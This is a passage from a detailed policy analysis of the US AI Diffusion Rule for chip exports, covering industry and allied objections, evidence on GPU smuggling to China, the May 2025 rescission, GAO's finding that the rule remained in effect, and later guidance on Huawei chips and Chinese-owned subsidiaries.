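Developers in Malaysia were planning for customers of that size. Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity being built there over a few years. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The 50,000 H100s in Malaysia's cap would therefore have needed about 70 megawatts, just over 2 per cent of the planned capacity. Developers could have filled some of the rest with ordinary servers, but they would have depended on UVEUs and NVEUs for AI. If Microsoft had reached its limit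 and few others had won approval, landlords in Johor would have had unused space, and a local provider with 125 servers a year under LPP might have been able to negotiate a lower rent.

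## The dispute over the rule, January to May 2025

Companies and analysts argued about the rule for four months without knowing whether it would survive, writing for officials who could still change it. President Trump took office a week after BIS released it. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate the new officials, and Harithas thought they would more likely than not embrace and expand it. By 8 May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was reporting that the administration meant to repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler, although it had apparently not made a final decision.

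### Small providers and the hyperscalers

Two days after the release, Patel and colleagues wrote that BIS had designed the rule to give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign providers and Tier 2 neoclouds. They called the result "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, told BIS in April that UVEU status appeared designed to create a "global oligopoly" of large clouds. It thought smaller American clouds would be at a disadvantage too.

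Harithas explained how local companies could lose business even if BIS never refused them anything. A data-centre developer in Malaysia borrows heavily, expecting customers to move in quickly, and must make its loan payments whether or not there are GPUs in the racks. If it has to wait for NVEU approval, its safest choice is to lease the space to a hyperscaler that already has UVEU status. Harithas wrote that the hyperscaler could install its chips immediately, which overlooks the advance notice it sometimes had to give BIS. But that notice period was fixed, while an NVEU applicant had no deadline to plan around.

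CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* said that a Tier 2 company that wanted significant computing power had to work with a UVEU or become an NVEU. This leaves out ordinary licences, which could have served a company with 15,000 H100s for as long as its country's cap had room. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that companies might apply early partly to block their competitors, and that one hyperscaler could fill a cap by itself. Only a hyperscaler without trusted status could have filled a cap this way.

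Defenders of the rule had two answers: the White House's claim that most orders were small enough for LPP, and the argument that a few large operators are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. Harithas, who criticised much of the rule, described its aim as moving chips into "narrow, auditable corridors". The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had enough staff to enforce the rule, and a staff shortage would strengthen the case for having fewer operators to inspect.

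LPP would have suited a provider that adds 1,000 H100s a year and stays that size, but not one that hopes to become large. CoreWeave (2025), an American neocloud, told a Senate committee in May that its fleet had grown from about 17,000 GPUs to more than 250,000 in roughly two years. Many of those chips were weaker than the H100, but a company in Jakarta could not have come close to such growth with LPP and licences, because all buyers in Indonesia would have shared a cap of 50,000 H100s. The NVEU ceilings would have left enough room if the company could get that status.

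Patel and colleagues were therefore right that the rule favoured large clouds from Tier 1, at least above a certain size. They had less support for calling this "capture", because they did not show that the three companies had asked for these terms, and Microsoft soon campaigned against the caps. However, the advantage for American companies in general was openly acknowledged. The AI developer Anthropic, which supported the rule, wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the caps and domestic requirements were meant to ensure that construction "takes place in America and by American firms".

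Patel and colleagues also suggested that the loss would be modest in global terms. Renting out GPUs takes less technical skill than running a traditional cloud, so local companies had been able to enter the business, often with government subsidies. But the market for these national AI clouds was small by world standards, and Patel and colleagues expected the rule to slow its growth only slightly. The loss could still have been serious for a provider whose entire business was in that market.

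### Ordinary cloud computing under export control

Oracle attacked the rule before it was published. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, posted on 5 January, Oracle executive vice president Glueck (2025) argued from a draft that BIS was about to regulate nearly all commercial cloud computing in the world for the first time. Glueck wrote that GPUs had become an ordinary part of cloud services, and that banks used them to detect fraud, hospitals to improve care and software companies to add features. Hundreds or thousands of data centres contained GPUs, Glueck argued, but in numbers far too small to train a dangerous model.

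Glueck accepted controls on weapons work and on frontier training. But he argued that BIS could have identified the clusters large enough for frontier training, which draw so much power that "you can see them from Mars", and regulated only those. He also objected to requiring FedRAMP High, a standard that thousands of commercial data centres abroad had no reason to meet.

Some of Glueck's criticisms no longer applied once BIS published the final text. He had dismissed LPP as nearly meaningless because the draft seemed to place it under the country caps. The final rule gave each buyer its own allowance outside those caps. Companies had 120 days to comply, twice what Glueck expected, and only those that wanted trusted status had to meet FedRAMP High. His broader complaint remained valid, because a supplier still needed a licence or an exception for every destination.

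BIS covered small shipments because a rule for giant clusters alone would have missed chips that left Singapore or Kuala Lumpur a few servers at a time and were regrouped in China. Glueck thought this fear was unfounded for American cloud providers, which watch their GPUs closely because they earn money from them. His argument holds up well for Oracle's own data centres, but it does not apply to a trading company that buys servers only to resell them.

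The Semiconductor Industry Association had more practical complaints, several of which concerned small providers directly:

- A server maker usually knows who will use its machines even when a distributor makes the sale, because it has to plan the networking and power supply. BIS therefore had little reason to exclude distributor sales from LPP.
- The exception for manufacturing and storage did not cover repair or refurbishment, so companies would have needed another exception or a licence for that work.
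- BIS defined "ultimate consignee" one way for LPP and another way in the rest of the regulations.
- Some members had seen the TPP of their products rise almost fourfold in two years, so the LPP allowance would soon cover very few chips.

It also warned that a country with chip-packaging plants could reach its cap because of chips that only passed through those plants. In its example, chips with a real TPP of 0.9 million added 2.7 million to the totals of the countries they passed through. The problem would have been smaller than the example suggests, because shipments under the manufacturing exception did not count towards the cap.

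Nvidia opposed the entire rule. Its vice president Ned Finkle accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes" and said the controls would do nothing for American security. He also complained that they covered technology already found in gaming PCs. They did, but the exception for processors not designed for data centres still let gaming cards go to any country outside Tier 3 without a licence. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia held over 80 per cent of the GPU market and that its stock fell on the day of the rule's release.

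Microsoft wanted to keep part of the rule. In February, in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, it called for an end to the caps but praised the security standards and the requirements for trusted operators. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that customers would not commit to Microsoft unless they were confident of getting more computing power later. Smith repeated the proposal to the Senate in May in *Winning the AI race* (2025).

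These positions fit what each company sells. Nvidia earns money on a chip whether the buyer is Microsoft or a start-up in Jakarta, so it loses from a limit on any buyer. Microsoft competes with the start-up, and although it stood to lose from the limits on its own sites abroad, it could expect to meet the security standards much more easily than a small rival could. Oracle also had experience of FedRAMP High, but according to Harithas it had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7 per cent limit. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but they do mean that the companies' agreement on the caps tells us little about what would have been best for small providers.

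### Allies in the second tier

European Union officials feared that the rule would limit access to the chips they needed, according to Morrison Foerster. In Warsaw in February, Smith and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, announced a $700 million data-centre expansion. Smith reported afterwards that Polish leaders were asking why Washington had put their country in Tier 2. The complaint is plausible, although Smith had an interest in passing it on. Harithas expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted, because they had strongly supported American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

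DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association that says it represents more than 45,000 businesses, made the European case in the most detail. It asked BIS to treat the EU as one entity and put every member state in Tier 1, citing the single market and growing joint defence projects. It also objected that the caps might keep Tier 2 countries from building clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That objection was unlikely to persuade BIS, which had set the caps partly for this purpose.

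The single-market argument was stronger. Goods cross from Germany into Poland without customs checks, so the boundary between the tiers would have depended on buyers keeping the promises they had signed. A single tier for the whole EU would have been easier to enforce, although BIS could also have achieved that by moving countries like Germany down to Poland's tier.

The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested using the existing country groups A:5 and A:6, which already reflected official judgements about risk. It wrote that more than twenty NATO allies were in Tier 2, but the correct number is 19. Harithas inferred that the US government wanted partners whose re-export controls matched its own, and that it saw parts of Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as diversion risks. This might explain why Poland or Malaysia was placed in Tier 2, but without a published assessment neither government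 could know what it had to improve.

Gulf governments had less to complain about, because chip exports to their countries had required licences since 2023. Harithas thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome clearer terms and was well placed to obtain trusted status for its companies. India and Malaysia lost more, because both had been able to import chips without licences. Harithas expected such countries to accept the caps publicly while privately resenting them.

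Harithas also expected that, with one cap for everyone, governments in those countries would want national projects to get GPUs first. A small rental company might then have had to compete for the cap with its own government, which it also needed for any NVEU application. To reduce the resentment, Harithas proposed a "Tier 2A", with higher caps and faster approvals for countries that had large investments at stake and agreed to stricter enforcement. Anthropic likewise wanted a way for countries with good controls to move up.

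### Smuggling through third countries

The security case for the rule was based on how chips had been reaching China. Patel and colleagues described buyers in unrestricted countries who re-exported Nvidia GPUs, and wrote that Chinese clouds and marketplaces offered a meaningful number of H100s. BIS often had no record of the original sale. A worldwide licence requirement would have given it a record, or at least a signed certification.

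Nobody knew how many chips were involved. In October 2023, the think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that the number entering China that year was probably in the hundreds and possibly in the low thousands. It had evidence of underground markets in Shenzhen for small quantities, and thought larger operations could be lucrative. Even 3,000 chips would have been only 2 per cent of the H100s that Microsoft is thought to have received that year.

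By spring 2025 there were signs of much larger deals. Anthropic's comment cited Singaporean prosecutors' allegations about a $390 million scheme, which it said supplied the Chinese developer DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips. It also cited reporting that several smuggling networks regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million. Anthropic priced an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. At that price, $390 million would have bought roughly 16,600 H100s, almost ten times one buyer's yearly LPP allowance. Under the rule, the organisers would have needed a licence or would have had to spread the purchases across at least ten apparently unrelated companies.

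The comment's other examples were weaker, because they show that people smuggle electronics into China but provide little evidence about AI chips. One network sent 53,000 chips to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. They were worth only $12 million, or about $226 each, so they cannot have been H100s or anything similar. A traveller who hid processors under a false pregnancy bump was carrying ordinary Intel desktop chips.

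Small purchases were the hardest part of the problem, and the rule's supporters disagreed with BIS about them. Anthropic asked BIS to lower the LPP allowance because a $40 million order could go ahead without being reviewed or counted towards a cap. Anthropic conceded that the allowance served legitimate buyers, and it left the new number to the four departments that reviewed trusted operators.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's concern about small orders. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which would buy about 11 H100s at Anthropic's price. Any of them would have fitted easily within one buyer's LPP allowance. C4ADS stressed that its count is almost certainly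 too low.

But C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. Harithas estimated that 50,000 H100s, a full national cap, would cost about $1.25 billion, so Megaspeed's imports were worth more than three times that. Suspicion therefore extended to large companies too. Epoch AI later concluded that the larger operations CNAS had predicted appeared to have arrived. CNAS revised its advice on prevention in June, too late for the debate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

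The strictest security requirements would have done little to stop the known smuggling. BIS reserved guards, audits and staff vetting for trusted operators, while the smuggling ran mostly through trading companies and other intermediaries that would never have applied for that status. Against these intermediaries, the useful parts of the rule were the licence requirement and the LPP certifications, if BIS had enough people to read them. Anthropic and Microsoft both asked for more resources for BIS.

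Chinese companies could also use chips abroad without smuggling them. Patel and colleagues noted that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had unrestricted access to GPUs through cloud companies outside China. Harithas expected ByteDance to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Patel and colleagues wrote that BIS deliberately left much of this access open so that Chinese companies would depend on American services that Washington could later cut off.

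### Whether buyers would turn to Chinese chips

BIS also wanted the world to keep using American technology. In the subtitle of *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. Most of the industry argued that caps would do the opposite. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, told the Senate that countries without access to American products would adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for ‘Light-Touch’ AI Regulations*.

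Smith compared the danger with the spread of 5G, when Huawei used government subsidies to sell telephone networks across the developing world before American officials grasped the security problem. Smith testified that China was now starting to offer subsidised chips and promising to build local data centres, but named no country that had accepted such an offer. Semafor (2025) reported Smith's claim that Beijing was already using the rule to argue that countries could not rely on the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association offered slightly more evidence, including a Huawei data centre in Egypt and Alibaba's sale of AI tools overseas, but both companies were expanding abroad before the rule took effect.

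The figures on Chinese supply in early 2025 did not suggest that Huawei could soon replace Nvidia:

| Measure | Chinese chips | American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, in trillions of operations a second | 280 to 400 (Huawei Ascend 910B) | 2,250 (Nvidia Blackwell) |
| Speed per watt, in the same unit | 1.04 (Huawei Ascend 910C) | 2.08 (Nvidia GB200) |
| Quantity | 1.8 million Ascend chips made by the end of 2025 | 14.3 million accelerators for US labs and hyperscalers |
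| Use in 263 AI models with known hardware | 2 models | Nvidia chips in use at 31 Chinese organisations alone |

Harithas collected all of these figures except the speeds per watt, which come from Anthropic. The quantities are forecasts by SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Patel and colleagues' article. Anthropic also said that only about a fifth of the 910B chips came out of the factory without defects. Harithas concluded that China would need most of the chips it made at home.

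Even so, a small share of that output could have supplied a country such as Malaysia or Egypt, though it would have fallen far short of supplying all of Tier 2. If China had exported 5 per cent of 1.8 million chips, those 90,000 chips would have had the speed of roughly 25,000 to 71,000 H100s, depending on the mix of models. That is about half to one and a half times the national cap.

A small rental company would have been reluctant to buy Chinese chips. Its customers write their software for Nvidia's chips and would have had to adapt it, and DeepSeek reportedly thought that Chinese hardware and software were years from being a real alternative. Buying Chinese chips would also have made it harder for the company to become an NVEU, because applicants had to end their dependence on them. A provider that bought Ascends in case the cap was reached might therefore have lost its chance at NVEU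 status, which was its best way around the cap.

The critics had the better argument about the longer run. Harithas doubted that Tier 2 countries would simply turn to China, and thought some might work together on modest chips of their own for particular industrial uses. These chips would not match Nvidia's, but they would make the countries less dependent on Washington.

Both sides cited DeepSeek, which released cheap and capable models within days of the rule. The Cato Institute argued that this proved American leadership was far from secure and American developers needed users everywhere. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. A company can do well with few chips and still want more, so both points can be true.

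The longer run matters less if AI develops quickly. Patel and colleagues thought the rule was justified if control of AI would soon decide which country dominates the world, and short-sighted if the economic effects came slowly. Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems as early as late 2026 or 2027. On that timetable, a Chinese chip industry that caught up in 2032 would do so too late to matter. Companies planning to sell chips and cloud services for decades had reason to give the longer run more weight.

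### Who spoke for small providers

Few small providers seem to have submitted any of the 67 comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received. The organisations that published their submissions included two trade associations, Anthropic and several think tanks, but apparently no small GPU rental company from outside the United States. The think tanks had other concerns. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* started from the role of AI in national security, and MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discussed catastrophic risks and a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development.

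*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) names four executives who testified at the Senate hearing, and they too came from American companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. CoreWeave came closest to the small providers' point of view, saying that regulatory uncertainty, including over export controls, weighed most heavily on newer and more specialised companies. But it had a quarter of a million GPUs, and its sites were in the United States and Europe.

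Small providers may have had good reasons to stay silent. A company with twelve employees rarely has a lawyer who follows the Federal Register. Many small providers would have stayed within the LPP limit, and by May the press was reporting that the rule would probably be dropped. Because they stayed silent, officials heard about them mainly from their suppliers and competitors, whose proposals would have affected small providers very differently.

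| Proposal from | Change wanted | Likely effect on small overseas providers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | No rule of this kind | Free imports in Malaysia and Poland; a licence for every H100 in the Gulf, as before |
| Glueck, for Oracle | Controls only on very large clusters, dangerous uses and restricted users | Hardly any would need approval |
| Microsoft | No caps, but the same security standards | No danger of a full cap; possibly audits even for small orders |
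| Semiconductor Industry Association | Existing country groups; fewer limits on distributors under LPP | Probably top-tier terms in Poland and India; easier purchases elsewhere |
| DIGITALEUROPE | The whole EU in Tier 1 | Free imports for a Polish company; no change for a Malaysian one |
| Anthropic | A lower LPP allowance | An earlier need for licences, in competition for the cap |

Microsoft's proposal to drop the caps but keep the security standards is the hardest to judge. It would have helped a company like the Indian provider with 15,000 H100s. But Microsoft praised the standards because they would keep advanced chips away from companies that did not meet them. Taken literally, that is stricter than BIS's rule, which required no audit under LPP. A Malaysian company adding 125 servers a year would have been better off with the caps and LPP than with no caps and a FedRAMP audit.

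## The May 2025 rescission and the controls that stayed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either.

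BIS said it was rescinding the rule because the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia, Oracle and the European trade associations had made much the same complaints. Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries, but did not name the trusted countries or say how BIS would identify them.

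### Not enforcing a rule and repealing it

To repeal a regulation, an agency has to issue another one that deletes the text. BIS had only promised not to punish anyone for ignoring it. If a distributor sent 125 H100 servers to Kuala Lumpur in July 2025 with neither a licence nor an LPP certification, it violated the regulations as written and relied on a non-enforcement instruction that a later official could withdraw without amending the regulations.

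BIS described its action inconsistently. The web version of its press release "announced" a rescission, while a PDF dated a day earlier "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noticed the difference when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, found that the Commerce Department had not yet taken any of the steps needed for a repeal, so the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect".

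GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before they can take effect. The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that an agency using its discretion leaves people's duties in place, and gave the example of a grace period for student loans, during which borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing. The department had instead set aside a whole system of licences and exceptions, and told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

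The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had no legally valid exemption from the rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) says the practical effect was probably small, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. For a provider in Warsaw, that was surely right. But a bank's lawyer who looked up the regulations in spring 2026 would still have found a worldwide licence requirement, and would have had to explain to the bank why a press release mattered more than the regulations. The rule's text stayed in the EAR for 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it.

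### What remained and what fell away

Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a law firm's alert on the announcement, described the controls as going back to where they had stood in December 2024. On that reading, these controls still applied to a small overseas provider or its suppliers:

- the licence requirements of 2022 and 2023, which depended on country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and covered 45 countries;
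- the October 2024 programme for approving data centres in advance (VEU);
- the prohibitions on weapons and military uses, and on unlicensed dealings with companies on the Entity List, which applied everywhere.

Chip foundries also stayed under a separate rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the day after the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) was still maintaining that rule in April 2026, when it extended one of the deadlines.

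The status of the data-centre programme was less certain than that of the other controls. The AI Diffusion Rule had split the programme into universal (UVEU) and national (NVEU) versions. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the split among the rule's changes. If BIS no longer applied it, the October 2024 version should have come back into effect. But the regulations still contained UVEU and NVEU status, and the announcement did not mention data-centre approvals. An operator in Riyadh would have been wise to ask BIS which set of conditions it had to meet.

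The January rule's other additions lost their practical effect: the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps, UVEU and NVEU status, the controls on model weights, and the exceptions for small orders (LPP), for Tier 1 companies (AIA) and for manufacturing (ACM). The change affected providers very differently.

| Company buying H100s | If BIS had enforced the rule | After 13 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
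| Local provider in Malaysia, India or Poland | About 1,700 a year under LPP, then a licence under the cap or NVEU status | No licence, no limit on quantity |
| Local provider in the Gulf, Vietnam or Kazakhstan | The same | A licence for every chip, with approval presumed and no published cap |
| Polish provider with a site in Frankfurt | LPP, a licence or NVEU status | No licence, no limit |
| American hyperscaler in Malaysia | UVEU status, with at most 7% of its fleet there | No licence, no limit |
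| Chinese-owned provider in Singapore | A licence, with denial presumed | The same, according to BIS, though others disputed it |

The Indian provider that wanted 15,000 H100s gained the most. It no longer needed to worry about the cap filling up or about an arrangement between New Delhi and Washington. It lost some protection from large competitors, because a hyperscaler could now put as many chips in India as it liked, but few small companies would have chosen the caps for that protection.

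The rescission made things worse for a provider in Kazakhstan that wanted 200 H100s. The provider lost the use of LPP, assuming BIS would have corrected the drafting slip, and its supplier needed a licence again.

### The warning about Huawei's chips

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. One of them, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerned Chinese AI chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the regulations, or is about to, in connection with it.

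To apply American law to a chip designed in China and perhaps made there too, BIS relied on the foreign direct product rule. It reasoned that the rule probably covered the chip because of the software used to design it or the equipment used to make it. If the chip was as powerful as those on the control list, sending the design files to the factory and delivering the finished chips each probably required a licence. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List would also have required one. BIS saw a "high probability" that these requirements had applied, and presumed a violation unless someone had obtained the authorisations.

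The warning named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. It covered any chip above the threshold from a company that was based, or had its ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. A provider that wanted to use one was supposed to confirm with its supplier that BIS had authorised both the transfer of the design and the delivery of the chip. Few Ascend suppliers could have confirmed this. BIS said it would not pursue companies that obtained a chip only to analyse it, for example by taking it apart.

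The possible penalties included fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would be the most damaging for a rental company, because it could no longer buy from Nvidia or AMD. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that no American had to be involved, so BIS could claim authority over a Malaysian company using Ascend chips in Malaysia.

China objected that the United States was trying to ban its chips worldwide on a mere presumption, and threatened legal action against companies that complied. Export Compliance Daily reported in *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) that BIS softened the wording of its press release within days but kept the guidance. A provider in Johor with Chinese customers could face US enforcement for installing Ascends, and Chinese legal action for refusing to install them on American orders. Sheppard Mullin,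 in the National Law Review, thought Southeast Asian cloud providers would consider Huawei's chips if they had to use them to serve China, the region's largest customer. The guidance made using those chips much riskier for a company that also needed Nvidia's.

### What a provider had to ask its customers

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was mainly for companies that sell chips, and it listed 11 red flags. Several are typical of front companies, such as a residential address, a virtual office, or a website that differs suspiciously between its English and other versions. Others would fit an honest start-up just as well. A buyer raised a flag if it had received no advanced chips before October 2022, and sellers were supposed to check whether it had been founded after that date, as many GPU rental companies were. A buyer in Dubai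 or Hanoi raised another flag simply because its country was on the licence list.

Two flags were about data centres. A seller was supposed to be suspicious if the data centre could not confirm that it had enough power, cooling and space for the servers, or if a rental company could not confirm that all its users had their headquarters outside China.

BIS also told sellers to look more closely at data centres that could run 10 megawatts or more of these servers. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads, that is about 7,000 chips. Most small providers have fewer, but the threshold applied to the whole data centre, so a tenant with 60 racks in a large building in Johor might have attracted extra scrutiny because of other tenants' servers. BIS recommended that sellers visit the site or send an independent auditor.

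BIS presented its questions as suggestions that sellers could add to their existing forms. For a provider with one or two distributors, they were almost as binding as requirements, because a distributor that didn't like the answers could sell its servers to someone else. BIS also warned sellers that they could not escape liability by avoiding information.

A provider could hardly have answered its supplier's questions truthfully without questioning its own customers, although BIS did not write a questionnaire for people who rent GPUs.

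| What the supplier might ask the provider for | What the provider then had to learn from a new customer |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that no user has its headquarters in China | The customer's legal name, headquarters and ultimate parent |
| A statement that it does not provide chips for training AI models on behalf of companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Whether the customer will train models or only run them, and for whom |
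| A promise that the chips will not serve weapons or military-intelligence purposes | What the customer does, and whether it works for armed forces or intelligence services |
| A promise to follow the EAR and pass the requirements on | The customer's written agreement to the same terms, including for anyone to whom it resells access |

Suppose a Singapore company founded in 2024 asks a provider in Johor for 64 servers for three months. The provider learns that the customer has a parent in Hangzhou and wants to train a model to recommend products to online shoppers. The EAR did not forbid the rental. But if the provider accepted, it could not truthfully sign the statement about training when it next ordered chips. Its supplier would then have a red flag to resolve, and the provider might have to give up a good customer to get its next delivery.

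### Training models for Chinese companies

The policy statement by BIS (2025), the third document, dealt with the provider's own legal position. BIS called it an update to its earlier advisory opinions, which had treated renting out computers as outside the EAR. It now listed activities that might require a licence:

- sending chips to a rental company that will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
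- transferring chips that a rental company already has, if the recipient will use them for such training;
- providing support or services for such training, if the person or company doing so is American.

In each case the licence requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training an ordinary shopping model for the Hangzhou company did not meet that condition. Under the EAR, though, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If a customer stated on its website that it supplied Chinese military intelligence, the provider could not have defended itself by saying that nobody had told it.

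The item on transfers is hard to interpret because a new use counts as a transfer. If a provider stops using its servers for a hospital's image software and lets a Chinese weapons laboratory train a model on them, the use has changed even though the servers have not moved. BIS's older opinions suggest that this is still only a rental. The policy statement does not settle the matter, and a small provider would have been safest turning the laboratory away.

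Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Sheppard Mullin wrote that once BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, no American export control would restrict the rental of computing power as such, and that the guidance looked like an attempt to fill the gap. Miller & Chevalier thought BIS had quietly expanded its controls, because it had put rental companies on notice about Chinese customers and might later use that notice to argue that the companies knew of a violation. Both can be right, since renting to Chinese companies remained generally lawful but a provider that did so without asking questions had a weaker defence than before.

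BIS could also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military intelligence for Chinese parties, even if the company had broken no rule. This was probably the most serious threat to a small provider, because BIS did not have to prove a violation in court and a listed company's suppliers would need a licence for every new server.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

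In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the January rule, which put in doubt the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. For the most strictly controlled chips, the January rule had moved that requirement from section 744.23 of the EAR, which concerns particular users and uses, into the worldwide licence requirement in section 742.6. Some officials and lawyers therefore concluded that the 2023 requirement no longer applied.

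On that reading, a distributor could sell B200s to Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. That result would have been unintended, and also odd, because the weaker data-centre chips apparently stayed under section 744.23 and would still have needed a licence.

The May 2025 guidance contained support for both sides. BIS told sellers to find out whether a customer or its ultimate parent was based in China, and treated a refusal to answer as a red flag, which implies that ownership still mattered. But when BIS described what sellers should tell new customers about licences, it mentioned only shipments to countries in the three D groups, not the requirement for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

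The question became public a year later. On 29 May 2026, people outside the administration wrote an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", which spread quickly through the US government. Two days later, BIS posted its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In response to questions about whether it still enforced the 2023 requirement, BIS wrote that "the answer is yes". BIS argued that because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover sales to companies from Macau or D:5 countries, or to their subsidiaries. On 17 June, it added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that this applied to servers containing the chips as well as to the chips themselves.

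Hawkins reported for Bloomberg, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, that officials were still arguing about what the policy had been in the meantime. At least some believed such sales had been legal until that Sunday. An unnamed BIS official told Hawkins that there had never been a gap and that anyone who had made such a sale without a licence had broken the law. According to the memo, BIS had sent a company a written opinion in spring 2026 confirming that it needed no licence. The BIS official called this false, but said the agency was still checking its records for any other written message to that effect.

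BIS has the better argument about purpose. Kessler had promised to keep American technology from adversaries, and nobody in the administration had proposed letting Alibaba buy Blackwell chips abroad. Some companies had also continued to apply for licences to ship to Alibaba in Malaysia, so they were not sure they could ship without one.

The wording of the announcement is harder to reconcile with BIS's position. In it, BIS told officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and stated no exception for Chinese companies. GAO, which had the Commerce Department's written views when it examined the policy, described a "blanket" decision and recorded no such exception. GAO did not consider Chinese subsidiaries specifically, but its conclusion that the rule remained in effect does help BIS. The licence requirement in section 742.6 was still law, so an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary violated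 the regulation's text, as did every unlicensed sale to a Malaysian or Polish company. The dispute was over which of these violations BIS had promised to overlook, and a seller accused of making an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary could have argued that it had not been given fair warning.

It is not clear that anyone used the gap. Freifeld and Potkin wrote for Reuters that companies "may" have exported Nvidia's best chips to Chinese subsidiaries. investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) relayed one anonymous industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips might have gone abroad this way. Even 200,000 H100s would have been four times the AI Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country. But Hawkins could not establish that any such sale had taken place.

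Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* suggested that the gap could explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Large data centres for American cloud companies could also explain it, since they no longer needed licences either. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always behaved as if it did not exist. Nvidia and AMD were already under separate restrictions on selling to Chinese customers anywhere, so the gap mattered mostly for the companies that build their chips into servers, which are also the companies small providers buy from.

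Some officials also worried that the non-enforcement policy had weakened the foundry rule. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, said the foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its legal effect, so a foundry might have been free to make advanced chips for a Chinese company. BIS denied this as well, and was considering further guidance.

### What the statement meant for data centres

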